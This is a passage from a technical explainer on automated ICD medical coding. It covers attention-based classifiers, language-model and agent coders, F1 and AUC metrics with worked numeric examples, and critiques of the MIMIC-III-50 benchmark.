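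### The kidney injury code in numbers

Suppose the invented patient's summary had only three positions, and each position vector had two numbers instead of 50. For 584.9, let u be (1, 0), β be (2, 1) and b be −2.

| Words starting at the position | h | Score s | exp(s) | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "acute kidney injury …" | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.69 |
| "creatinine rising …" | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
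| "furosemide held …" | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.15 |

The three exponentials add up to 10.69, and 7.39 divided by 10.69 is 0.69. The weighted sum v is about (1.54, 0.54), so β · v + b is 3.07 + 0.54 − 2 = 1.61. The sigmoid of 1.61 is a probability of 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model assigns the code. If it had weighted the three positions equally, v would have been (1, 0) and the probability exactly 0.5.

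A real summary spreads the weight over far more positions. With 1,500 positions, one that scores 1.5 points above all the rest would receive only 0.3 percent of the weight, and it would need a lead of about 8 points to receive 69 percent. Training has to produce a gap that large for the model to pick out one phrase.

The pneumonia code, 486, is harder because the summary first mentions pneumonia as a concern and the words "ruled out" come more than ten words later, so no single window contains both. If a model puts most of its weight for 486 on the first mention, it has little evidence that the doctor dismissed the diagnosis. A model can still get the code right if the window around "pneumonia ruled out" scores higher and the filters have learned to treat that phrase differently from a mention of pneumonia alone.

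### Training, and the variant that reads code descriptions

Training compares the probabilities with the codes that the hospital recorded. The measure of error, called the loss, is the binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σₗ [yₗ log ŷₗ + (1 − yₗ) log(1 − ŷₗ)]

The sum runs over all codes l. yₗ is 1 if the hospital's coder assigned code l and 0 if not, ŷₗ is the model's probability for code l, and log is the natural logarithm. After each batch of 16 summaries, an algorithm adjusts the learned numbers slightly to lower the loss.

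In the worked example, the model's probability of 0.83 gives a loss of 0.18 if the coder assigned 584.9. If the coder forgot the code, the loss is 1.79, about ten times as large, and training lowers the probability that the model will give 584.9 the next time a summary mentions "acute kidney injury". A model trained on under-coded hospital records therefore learns to under-code.

For codes with few examples, Mullenbach and colleagues built a variant called DR-CAML, which also uses the official description of each code. A second small network turns the description of code l into a vector zₗ, and the loss gains another term:

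L + λ (1/n) Σ ‖zₗ − βₗ‖

This sum covers only the n codes that are correct for the training summary. The double bars denote the distance between the two vectors, and λ sets the term's weight. Codes with similar descriptions have similar zₗ, so the term pulls their βₗ together. What the model learns about 584.9 can then help it predict a rare form of acute kidney failure. The variant did slightly worse than plain CAML on the full code set, where it should have helped most, but better on the 50 most frequent codes.

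### Three successors, 2020 to 2022

The next three well-known models kept per-label attention and mostly changed how the network processes the text before the attention step. Researchers now use these models mainly as baselines.

MultiResCNN, which Fei Li and Hong Yu published in 2020, replaces CAML's fixed window with several parallel convolutions of different widths, so that some filters can pick up a two-word diagnosis and others a long phrase. Further convolutions on top have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train.

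LAAT, by Thanh Vu and colleagues in the same year, replaced the convolution with a bidirectional LSTM. This network processes the summary word by word in both directions and carries a running memory, so the vector for one word can depend on words far away. LAAT also passes each position's vector through another learned layer before scoring it, which changes the score to u · tanh(W′hₙ), where W′ is another table of weights and tanh maps numbers to the range from −1 to 1. For infrequent codes, it also predicts the broad category and uses that prediction when deciding on the full code. Category 584 covers every kind of acute kidney failure, so the model has more training examples for it than for any one code beneath it.

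PLM-ICD, by Chao-Wei Huang and colleagues in 2022, uses RoBERTa, a BERT-type language model pretrained on large amounts of biomedical text. BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so PLM-ICD splits the summary into segments, processes each one separately and joins the results before applying the attention. This keeps all the text, but words in one segment can't affect how the network represents words in another.

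PLM-ICD has lasted longest, and in September 2026 *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* still used it to represent the best models of this type. *CoLa-ICD* builds on PLM-ICD's way of splitting the text and returns to the idea behind DR-CAML. It derives each code's attention vectors from the code's description, its synonyms, and phrases that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated for it, and it links codes that often occur together. On codes with ten or fewer examples, it reached a micro-F1 of 0.194, against 0.132 for the best earlier model in its comparison, but it still can't assign most of those codes reliably.

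### Language models that write out the codes

A large language model (LLM) can instead read the summary and write a list of codes as text. It does not score every code or apply a threshold. It has to produce each code correctly on its own, and any code it does not write is missing from the result.

Small models assign codes very badly without training for the task. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* tested two open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on the 50 most frequent MIMIC-III codes. The best micro-F1 from prompting alone was 0.18. The models sometimes chose wrong diagnoses, produced invalid codes, or put their answer where the scoring program couldn't find it.

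Fine-tuning, or further training on summaries paired with their correct codes, raised the larger model to 0.73. A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same summary, a program computes the F1 of each, and training makes the better ones more likely. For the invented patient, the answer "584.9, 486" has one correct code out of two and misses one of the two true codes, so its F1 is 0.5. The answer "584.9, 250.00, 486" has an F1 of 0.8. This stage brought the model to 0.74, against 0.68 for PLM-ICD on the same data.

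With several thousand codes, the order reversed. The fine-tuned model scored 0.46, or 0.57 after reinforcement learning, and PLM-ICD scored 0.60. The study attributes the remaining gap mainly to rare codes, which the language model has to generate from memory, whereas a classifier scores every code for each summary. A larger model may produce more of the rare codes. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on synthetic notes raised its F1 for exact codes from 0.18 to above 0.70, though that test used different data and also covered CPT, the American code set for doctors' services.

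An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama to write out the MIMIC-III-50 codes and got a micro-F1 of 0.40. When they replaced its text output with per-label attention, the same model reached 0.71, equal to PLM-ICD. They had 7,500 training summaries, while the newer study probably had several times as many because it kept the summaries that the 2018 benchmark had left out. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Per-label attention seems to work better than text output when the training set is small.

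### Codes that don't exist, and codes that are nearly right

Assigning ICD codes is difficult for a language model partly because the codes look nothing like ordinary language, and one wrong character can produce a code for another condition or no code at all. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that could question a simulated doctor who had the official descriptions of the correct codes. Even with no limit on questions, the system scored only 44 out of 100 on one set of synthetic notes, because the language model turned correct descriptions into similar but wrong codes.

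Software can rule out invalid codes by letting the model write, at each step, only characters that continue a real code. *Beyond ICD Codes* applies this restriction and also replaces the codes with new identifiers based on meaning. A program sorts the codes into groups and subgroups by their descriptions and synonyms, and each code's identifier is its path through the groups. Acute systolic heart failure (I50.21) becomes 40-109-0, acute diastolic heart failure (I50.31) becomes 40-109-1, and chronic systolic heart failure (I50.22) becomes 40-110-0. The model can therefore choose heart failure first and the specific type in later steps. On MIMIC-III, micro-F1 was 2.3 to 3.8 points out of 100 higher with the new identifiers than with the original codes, with output restricted to valid strings in both cases.

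Checking codes after a model proposes them is simpler. In *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposes codes, a lookup table flags any that don't exist, and a second agent, the Judge, reviews the rest against the summary. An agent is a language model with its own instructions for one part of a job, often with access to search tools or reference files. The lookup doesn't check whether a real code fits the patient, so if the pneumonia code J18.9 were wrong for a patient, only the Judge could reject it.

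Ghaffari and colleagues also gave the agents written lessons from mistakes on 25 earlier summaries. On 250 MIMIC-IV summaries, the lessons raised precision from 36 to 40 percent and lowered recall from 48 to 45 percent, so the agents assigned fewer wrong codes but missed more correct ones. Overall F1 did not change significantly.

### Searching for candidate codes first

Another way to avoid invented codes is to have the model choose from a list of real ones. The full list of more than 70,000 is too long to give the model with every summary, so the system first has to search it.

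Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, built such a system around GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The language model first picks out the codeable conditions and rewrites each as a search query, spelling out abbreviations, so that "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". A search program then searches for matching codes by working down the ICD hierarchy from broad categories to specific codes. It scores each code by averaging the code's match to the query with the score of the category above it, and it follows many branches in case the right code lies under a low-scoring category. A second program ranks the results, and the language model checks the remaining codes against the summary and against written coding rules, such as an instruction to list an underlying disease first.

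Chen and colleagues measured the candidates at each stage on MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III stays that professional coders recoded in ICD-10:

| Stage | Codes per note | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 467 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| After ranking | 49 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| After the final check | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The initial search missed about a quarter of the correct codes, and the later stages almost never recover them. The final check improved precision the most, and without it F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.19. The coding rules had little effect overall because only 30 of the 541 correct codes depended on them, but KREL found 20 of those 30.

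### Code Like Humans

Motzfeldt and colleagues modelled their system, *Code Like Humans*, on the steps that coders in Britain's National Health Service follow. These coders begin with the alphabetic index, which earlier systems did not use. The system has four agents, all running on the same language model with different instructions.

1. The evidence extractor copies out phrases that may justify a code. From the invented patient's summary it should take "acute kidney injury on day 3".
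2. For each phrase, a search program finds the ten closest terms in the alphabetic index, and the index navigator picks those that fit. The index leads from "injury, kidney, acute" to N17.9.
3. The tabular validator receives the candidate codes, the summary and the official guidelines for the relevant chapter, and chooses the most specific code that the text supports.
4. The code reconciler compares the remaining codes, removes those that exclude each other and puts the list in order.

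Because the codes come from the index, the system can in principle assign any of the 70,000, including codes that no training summary contains. When the classification changes each year, a hospital would replace the reference files without changing the model, whereas PLM-ICD would need new training data.

The test on MDACE used language models of several sizes, and in most runs the systems chose only from the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in the dataset.

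| System | Codes to choose from | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, with the code list in its prompt | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Code Like Humans, 70 billion | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Code Like Humans, 235 billion | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Code Like Humans, 70 billion | 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The four steps helped, since the same 70-billion-parameter model scored much lower when it was given only the list of codes. The largest version scored higher than PLM-ICD on macro-F1, which counts rare codes as much as common ones, but lower on micro-F1, where PLM-ICD had the advantage of having been trained on records from the same hospital. Each system got the complete set of codes right in only about 2 percent of cases.

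Most of the correct codes that the largest version missed were lost at the first step. Phrases from the first agent, the extractor, led to 62 percent of the correct codes, and 47 percent remained at the end. The extractor tended to miss abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), remarks such as "quit smoking", drug names that imply a condition, and mentions of depression or anxiety. Motzfeldt and colleagues concluded that neither their system nor the classifiers could replace human coders, and recommended building tools to assist the coders.

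### Symphony, and how far it improves on the 2025 system

Corti's next version is the strongest comparable system of 2026. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony for Medical Coding*, kept the four steps and added what they describe as more built-in knowledge and better reasoning and search. They give few details, so outsiders can't tell which change did the work. On MDACE, with all ICD-10-CM codes allowed, Corti compared it with its predecessor and with general models from early 2026:

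| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Like Humans | 0.307 | 0.519 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 0.660 | 0.431 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with coding tools | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Symphony | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.550 |

The specialized system scored far higher than Code Like Humans but only about 3 points higher than GPT-5.4, a general model that had no index or guidelines. GPT-5.4 was also far ahead of the 2025 agents. It did slightly worse, at 0.499, when Corti gave it coding tools.

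These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because this time Corti joined all the notes from a stay into one document, as single notes often lacked the evidence for a code. The comparison also comes from Corti, which sells Symphony. On Corti's private data, Symphony's F1 was 0.652 for outpatient visits and 0.445 for an American emergency department. For a British neurology department, which uses a different version of ICD-10, it was 0.329, against 0.181 for GPT-5.4. Edin and colleagues attribute some of the British errors to the hospital's coders, who often chose a general code where the notes supported a specific one.

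KREL may be nearly as good. It reached 0.51 on MDACE with the full ICD-10-CM list, where its developers measured Code Like Humans at 0.29, but they scored notes differently and used a weaker language model. *MedDCR* (Zheng, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) also uses agents, but lets the software choose the order of the steps. One agent proposes a workflow, another runs it, a third evaluates the result, and an archive keeps earlier designs for reuse.

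### An outside test of the agents

*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* tested the published software for Code Like Humans with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also tested PLM-ICD and an agent that could use nine search and reference tools in any order. A second set of 153 summaries contained injuries, which need several linked codes. If a patient breaks a hip falling at home, the coder records the fracture, the fall and the place where it happened.

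| Codes tested (micro-F1) | PLM-ICD | Code Like Humans | Free-form agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, all conditions | 0.227 | 0.560 | 0.354 |
| Common, all conditions | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.577 |
| Rare, injuries and their causes | 0.256 | 0.010 | 0.276 |
| Common, injuries and their causes | 0.435 | 0.013 | 0.280 |

Code Like Humans more than doubled PLM-ICD's score on rare codes, which supports the claim that searching the index makes up for missing examples. The system failed almost completely on injuries. The study attributes this to the fixed order of steps, which prevents the system from going back to look for the codes that must accompany an injury. The free-form agent could go back, but 66 to 86 percent of the injury and cause codes it missed, depending on the type, never appeared in its search results. Place-of-occurrence codes are easy to miss because a guideline requires them, but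 the summary may contain no phrase that would prompt a search.

The free-form agent's software also rejected any code that the agent had not already found in the reference files, so the agent could not submit an invented code. Precision was still poor, with 56 percent of submitted codes correct for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 percent for the weakest models. Depending on the model, the agent had looked up 74 to 95 percent of the wrong codes and checked them against their official entries before submitting them.

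## Measuring accuracy, and what the MIMIC-III-50 scores show

A program scores a model by comparing the codes the model assigned to each test summary with the codes the hospital's coders recorded, including the coders' mistakes.

Plain accuracy, the share of decisions that agree with the record, is not very useful here. The average training summary has 5.7 of the 50 codes, so a model that never assigned a code would be right on about 89 percent of its decisions. Researchers therefore ignore codes that neither the model nor the coder assigned and count three outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a code both assigned, a false positive (FP) is one only the model assigned, and a false negative (FN) is one only the coder assigned.

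### Precision, recall and the two F1 scores

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18.

Suppose a model predicts three codes, A, B and C, for a small set of summaries. A and B are common, and C occurs once.

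| Code | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, pooled | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The model never assigned code C, so its precision for that code is zero divided by zero, which scoring programs count as zero. *Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) gives the usual formulas for combining scores across codes. Micro-F1 uses the pooled counts in the last row, 18 / (18 + 3 + 4) = 0.72. Macro-F1 averages the three codes' F1 scores, (0.80 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 = 0.49.

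Most of the gap comes from the one summary with code C. If the model had predicted that code, micro-F1 would have risen to 0.77 and macro-F1 to 0.82. When there are thousands of rare codes, the same system can score high on one measure and low on the other. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system that predicted the 500 most common codes in MIMIC-III-full perfectly, and none of the others, would have a micro-F1 of 0.842 and a macro-F1 of 0.052.

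Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Parameter Selection* that researchers have also computed macro-F1 in two ways. Mullenbach and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the codes, then calculated F1 from the two averages. Most others calculate an F1 for each code and average those. For the three codes above, both methods give 0.49. But if one code has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, the first method gives 0.55, while the second gives 0.18, which is the F1 of each code.

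### Choosing the decision threshold

F1 depends on where the developers set the decision threshold. The invented heart failure patient's correct codes are acute kidney failure (584.9) and type 2 diabetes (250.00). Suppose a model gives these codes scores of 0.83 and 0.45. It also gives 0.55 to unspecified heart failure (428.0), 0.35 to pneumonia (486), 0.20 to high blood pressure (401.9) and less to the other 45 codes.

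| Threshold | Codes assigned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 584.9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 584.9, 428.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 584.9, 428.0, 250.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 584.9, 428.0, 250.00, 486 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Every row uses the same model. Developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best micro-F1 on the validation summaries, but they can also tune a separate threshold for each code. In *ACE-ICD*, per-code tuning raised macro-F1 on MIMIC-III-full from 0.132 to 0.143 without changing the model.

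*ShifaMind* uses a threshold of 0.5 for every model, arguing that tuning the threshold gives developers one more way to improve a score. But a fixed threshold puts a model at a disadvantage if its probabilities are generally low, even when it ranks the codes well. A hospital could tune the threshold on its own records, so tuned scores are probably closer to what it would get, provided the developers tuned every model in the comparison.

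The size of the probabilities also matters for health statistics, which depend much more on how many patients have a condition than on which ones. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024) therefore also tests models on 1,000 groups of summaries drawn from the test set. Within a group, a code wrongly added to one summary can cancel out the same code missed in another.

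### Precision at 5 and the area under the ROC curve

Precision at 5 is the share of a model's five highest-scored codes that are correct, and it needs no threshold. For the invented patient it is 2 out of 5, or 0.4, which is the highest possible score because she has only two of the 50 codes. Summaries with fewer than five codes keep the highest possible average below 1.

Mullenbach and colleagues chose this kind of measure for assisted coding, where a coder reviews a short, fixed list of suggestions, and they argued that precision matters more than recall there. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* disagrees, arguing that searching a record for a missing code takes more work than striking out a wrong one. It therefore adds recall at 5, which is 1.0 for this patient. It also points out that papers report these measures for different list lengths,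 which makes their results hard to compare.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of incorrect codes that the model assigns, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct code has a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The patient has 2 correct codes and 48 incorrect ones, which makes 96 pairs, and the model ranks the correct code higher in 95 of them. The AUC is therefore 0.99, though the same probabilities gave an F1 of 0.50 at the usual threshold.

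Micro-averaged area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be high even for a poor model, because most codes have nothing to do with a patient's illness and are easy to rank below the correct ones. In a 2018 test on MIMIC-III-full, a simple logistic regression on word counts had a micro-AUC of 0.937 and a micro-F1 of 0.272, while CAML, a neural network, had 0.986 and 0.539. Most papers report micro-AUC even though it barely separates a poor model from a much better one.

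### The scores from 2018 to 2021

On MIMIC-III-50, Mullenbach and colleagues reported a micro-F1 of 0.533 for logistic regression, 0.614 for CAML, 0.625 for a plain convolutional network without attention, and 0.633 for DR-CAML, the variant that reads code descriptions. The plain network outscored CAML here, although on the full code set per-label attention had raised micro-F1 from 0.419 to 0.539.

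Other groups then published improvements on the same split, most of them measured against the 2018 scores. MSATT-KG, which uses a medical knowledge graph, reached 0.684 in 2019. In 2020, MultiResCNN reached 0.670 and LAAT reached 0.715. LAAT's score looked like a ten-point gain over CAML in two years.

Liu and colleagues showed that much of the reported improvement over CAML came from a weak baseline. Mullenbach and colleagues had searched for CAML's best settings on MIMIC-III-full, including the number of filters, the number of words each filter covers, and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training to prevent overfitting). They then reused those settings on the 50 codes and adjusted only the learning rate by hand. The small set has far fewer training summaries, so there was no reason to expect the same settings to suit it. Mullenbach and colleagues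 suggested this themselves in 2018, and predicted that tuning CAML on the 50 codes would improve every measure.

Liu and colleagues first checked that they could reproduce the published scores. The original program and their own version both gave 0.610 for CAML and 0.626 for the plain network, very close to the published figures. They then tried 120 combinations of filter count, filter width and dropout on MIMIC-III-50, and repeated this with three random seeds, which set a network's starting values. For each seed, they averaged the test scores of the five models with the best precision at 5 on the validation set.

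| Model | Micro-F1 | Precision at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CAML, 2018 settings | 0.614 | 0.609 |
| Plain network, 2018 settings | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| Plain network, tuned | 0.659 | 0.634 |
| MultiResCNN | 0.670 | 0.641 |
| CAML, tuned | 0.684 | 0.651 |
| MSATT-KG | 0.684 | 0.644 |
| LAAT | 0.715 | 0.675 |

Tuned CAML scored between 0.682 and 0.686 with all three seeds, so the choice of seed made little difference. Of the 13 later results that Liu and colleagues collected, nine were below tuned CAML on micro-F1, one equalled it and three were above it, though only LAAT was clearly ahead. Three of the 13 were even below the tuned plain network.

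The experiment by Liu and colleagues removes most of the published evidence that the newer designs were better than CAML. It doesn't show that they were worse, because Liu and colleagues didn't retune the later models, some of which might also have improved, and LAAT read up to 4,000 tokens of each summary, while CAML read 2,500. Tuning also put CAML ahead of the plain network, as it did on the full code set. *Does the magic of BERT apply to medical code assignment* instead reported that a carefully trained plain network beat attention-based models on the frequent codes. On a set this small, careful training can matter as much as the design.

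The untuned CAML baseline is still in use. In August 2026, the 50-code table in *CoLa-ICD* listed a micro-F1 of 0.614 for CAML, and all five of its CAML figures are identical to those in the 2018 paper.

### The 2023 re-run of six models

Edin and colleagues also retrained the main models under identical conditions, tuning the settings and decision threshold for each. The models were the plain convolutional network, a recurrent network from the 2018 comparison (Bi-GRU), CAML, MultiResCNN, LAAT and PLM-ICD. Their new splits use stratified sampling to spread each code across the training, validation and test sets in similar proportions. Their cleaned version of MIMIC-III has 3,681 codes, down from 8,922.

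Several models had underperformed in earlier work because of poor splits, weak settings and insufficient evaluation. The new ranking is clearest in Edin and colleagues' results on MIMIC-IV, which cover all the codes in their version of the data, not just the top 50.

| Model | Micro-F1, ICD-9 | Macro-F1, ICD-9 | Micro-F1, ICD-10 | Macro-F1, ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.626 | 0.298 | 0.585 | 0.211 |
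| LAAT | 0.617 | 0.264 | 0.579 | 0.203 |
| MultiResCNN | 0.604 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.211 |
| CAML | 0.586 | 0.193 | 0.554 | 0.160 |
| Bi-GRU | 0.555 | 0.166 | 0.501 | 0.106 |
| Plain network | 0.524 | 0.126 | 0.472 | 0.080 |

Models published after 2018 do beat CAML here, but the gain is modest. PLM-ICD is 3 to 4 points ahead of CAML on micro-F1, compared with more than 10 points in the *CoLa-ICD* table that reuses the 2018 baseline. This comparison is rough because the data and code sets differ. The models differ more on macro-F1, where MultiResCNN matches or beats LAAT.

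Edin and colleagues also found that earlier papers had calculated macro-F1 badly, and that correcting the calculation doubled the scores. The earlier papers had probably averaged over codes that never occur in the test set. Mullenbach and colleagues gave their hypothetical system a macro-F1 of 0.052. Dividing its 500 perfect codes by 8,922, the number of codes in the database, gives 0.056, so they must have averaged over every code. Thousands of those codes are rare, and many never occur in the 3,372 test summaries. A code with no test examples can't have a true positive, so it scores zero however good the model is. If the three-code example included a fourth code that no test summary had, its macro-F1 would fall from 0.49 to 0.37.

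This makes macro-F1 scores from different papers very hard to compare. For PLM-ICD on MIMIC-IV with ICD-9 codes, Nguyen and colleagues reported a micro-F1 of 0.625 and a macro-F1 of 0.144, while Edin and colleagues reported 0.626 and 0.298. The two groups built their data differently, and their micro-F1 scores are almost the same, but the second macro-F1 is about twice the first.

The error analysis confirmed that all six models struggle with rare codes, while the length of a summary hardly mattered.

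### Where the scores stand in late 2026

The highest micro-F1 published on MIMIC-III-50 is 0.750, from *ACE-ICD* in November 2025. *CoLa-ICD* has the highest precision at 5.

| Model | Year | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Precision at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMN | 2022 | 0.725 | 0.683 | 0.680 |
| KEPT | 2022 | 0.729 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| MSAM | 2024 | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| ACE-ICD | 2025 | 0.750 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
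| CoLa-ICD | 2026 | 0.741 | 0.698 | 0.712 |

MSMN and MSAM match the summary against several synonyms of each code, and KEPT adds the code descriptions to the model's input along with the summary. ACE-ICD builds on KEPT.

ACE-ICD scores 13.6 points higher than CAML did in 2018, but 6.6 points higher than tuned CAML. About half of the apparent progress since 2018 therefore comes from tuning CAML's settings.

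The latest gains on MIMIC-III-50 are small enough to be hard to tell from differences in training. *CoLa-ICD* reports a micro-F1 of 0.719 for PLM-ICD, while *Structured Information Matters* (2025) reports 0.703. That 1.6-point difference is larger than ACE-ICD's 1.0-point lead over MSAM. ACE-ICD's developers averaged five runs and found a statistically significant improvement over KEPT, but they didn't run that test against MSAM. When they retrained KEPT from the same pretrained model they used for ACE-ICD, it reached 0.735. Their method therefore added about 1.5 points, and the better starting model accounts for some of the rest of the improvement over KEPT.

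Language models that write out the codes have scored in the same range, with 0.74 in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, though on different splits. *ACE-ICD* lists two systems built on GPT-4. One has a micro-F1 of 0.715, and the other has 0.589, which is worse than CAML in 2018, but the highest macro-F1 in the table, 0.748. Macro-F1 is rarely so far above micro-F1, which suggests that the second system's developers scored it differently. Both systems date from 2023 or 2024 and are poor evidence about current models.

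Scores on 50 codes from MIMIC-IV don't belong with the MIMIC-III-50 results. *ShifaMind* reports 0.716 for CAML and 0.699 for PLM-ICD on the MIMIC-IV codes, the reverse of the order that Edin and colleagues found on the full code sets. The paper's fixed threshold can't fully explain the reversal, because CAML also has the higher precision at 5 and ROC area, and neither depends on a threshold.

On MIMIC-III-full, ACE-ICD has a micro-F1 of 0.627 and a macro-F1 of 0.132. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.537 and 0.071 on the splits by Edin and colleagues. Ghaffari and colleagues' language-model agents scored 0.467 on 500 MIMIC-III summaries, but that is a third kind of average, the mean of the F1 scores for each summary. A stay with three codes therefore counts as much as one with thirty, and they warn against ranking the figure alongside micro-F1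 scores.

### The 2026 result on 15,761 codes

In *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) reported a micro-F1 of 0.709 on 50 codes and 0.527 on 15,761. Both figures come from MIMIC-IV and ICD-10-CM, so they aren't comparable with the MIMIC-III-50 scores. The system is a language model with 4 billion parameters that picks the relevant chapters of the classification, then the groups within them, and continues until it reaches complete codes. Singh and colleagues trained it on 5,000 summaries and tested it on 1,000.

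The new system beat LAAT, the strongest of three retrained older models, by 1.4 points on the 50 codes and 4.4 points on the full list. But the paper attributes the older models' weakness to having "only 2,000 training notes", so they apparently had less data than the new system. After its first 2,000 summaries, the new system had a micro-F1 of 0.478 on the full list, against 0.483 for LAAT. It did better than LAAT on rare codes at that stage, with a macro-F1 of 0.217 against 0.099.

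A score of 0.527 is also not high for MIMIC-IV. PLM-ICD scored 0.570 when Nguyen and colleagues trained it on far more summaries and tested it on an even longer list of ICD-10 codes, but the same design scored 0.196 in the test by Singh and colleagues. Their result is better evidence about learning from few examples than about the best accuracy now possible.

The new system's macro-F1 fell from 0.651 on 50 codes to 0.256 on the full list, even though the average covers only codes that occur in the test set. Many of the errors were near misses. Singh and colleagues also calculated an F1 that gives partial credit for the right branch of the classification, and it was 0.623 on the full list. The system found about 80 percent of the correct chapters but only 49 percent of the correct complete codes. A near miss might point a coder toward the right code, but it is still the wrong code for a claim.

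### What the average hides within the 50 codes

All 50 codes are common, yet a model's accuracy varies greatly from one to the next. *ACE-ICD* compares its F1 for some of the hardest codes with KEPT's:

| ICD-9-CM code | Meaning | KEPT | ACE-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| V15.82 | History of tobacco use | 0.127 | 0.334 |
| 99.04 | Transfusion of red blood cells (procedure) | 0.228 | 0.299 |
| 285.9 | Anaemia, unspecified | 0.245 | 0.359 |
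| 38.91 | Placing a catheter in an artery (procedure) | 0.280 | 0.436 |
| 37.23 | Catheter examination of both sides of the heart (procedure) | 0.352 | 0.514 |

ACE-ICD improved on KEPT for 39 of the 50 codes, and some of its largest gains were on these. But the model with the best overall micro-F1, 0.750, has an F1 of only about 0.3 for blood transfusion. A hospital that relied on the overall score would greatly overestimate how well the model codes transfusions.

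These codes are common, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the difficulty. Some of it may come from inconsistency in the recorded codes. When a summary mentions that a patient used to smoke, one coder may add V15.82 while another leaves it out as irrelevant to the stay. A model that treats two such patients the same way is then scored wrong on one of them.

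## How far the benchmark resembles real coding

A good score on MIMIC-III-50 may not mean good coding. If coders at one hospital differ over whether to record past smoking, a model's score partly measures how well it has learned their habits. The benchmark also leaves out most codes, gives the model less text than the coders had, and uses ICD-9, which American hospitals have dropped.

### The codes outside the top 50

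The 50 codes make up 33.92 percent of code assignments in MIMIC-III, according to Gan and colleagues. At least one of them appears in 93.95 percent of stays, but no stay has all its codes among them. Even the 800 most frequent codes include every code for only 20.48 percent of stays. A model with a perfect score on MIMIC-III-50 would therefore still miss at least one code for every stay.

MIMIC's patients are also unusually ill, and the median MIMIC-III summary has 14 codes. Gan and colleagues suggest that outpatient visits, which tend to involve fewer problems, would be easier to automate, but MIMIC does not include them. About half of all ICD-9-CM codes never appear in MIMIC-III, and some of those may be easy to assign.

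Many researchers have still relied on the 50 codes. Of 25 coding studies that Gan and colleagues reviewed, eight reported results only on the top 50, and four more reported both sets of results but used the top 50 to make their case. This matters if the best model on 50 codes is not the best on all of them. Gan and colleagues ranked the six models that Edin and colleagues had retrained by macro-averaged area under the ROC curve:

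| Rank | 50 codes | All codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | PLM-ICD | PLM-ICD |
| 2 | LAAT | MultiResCNN |
| 3 | MultiResCNN | LAAT |
| 4 | Plain network | CAML |
| 5 | CAML | Bi-GRU |
| 6 | Bi-GRU | Plain network |

Gan and colleagues describe the correlation between the two settings as low, which seems too strong for these six models. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It is calculated from the difference d between each model's two ranks:

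1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77

The same three models lead both lists. Only the plain network moves more than one place, from fourth to last, probably because per-label attention helps most when a code has few examples.

MIMIC-III-50 is a worse guide for systems designed to handle rare codes, because it includes only common ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Code Like Humans did much better than PLM-ICD on rare codes, an advantage that a test limited to common codes would have missed.

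### Exact match, the Jaccard score and human coders

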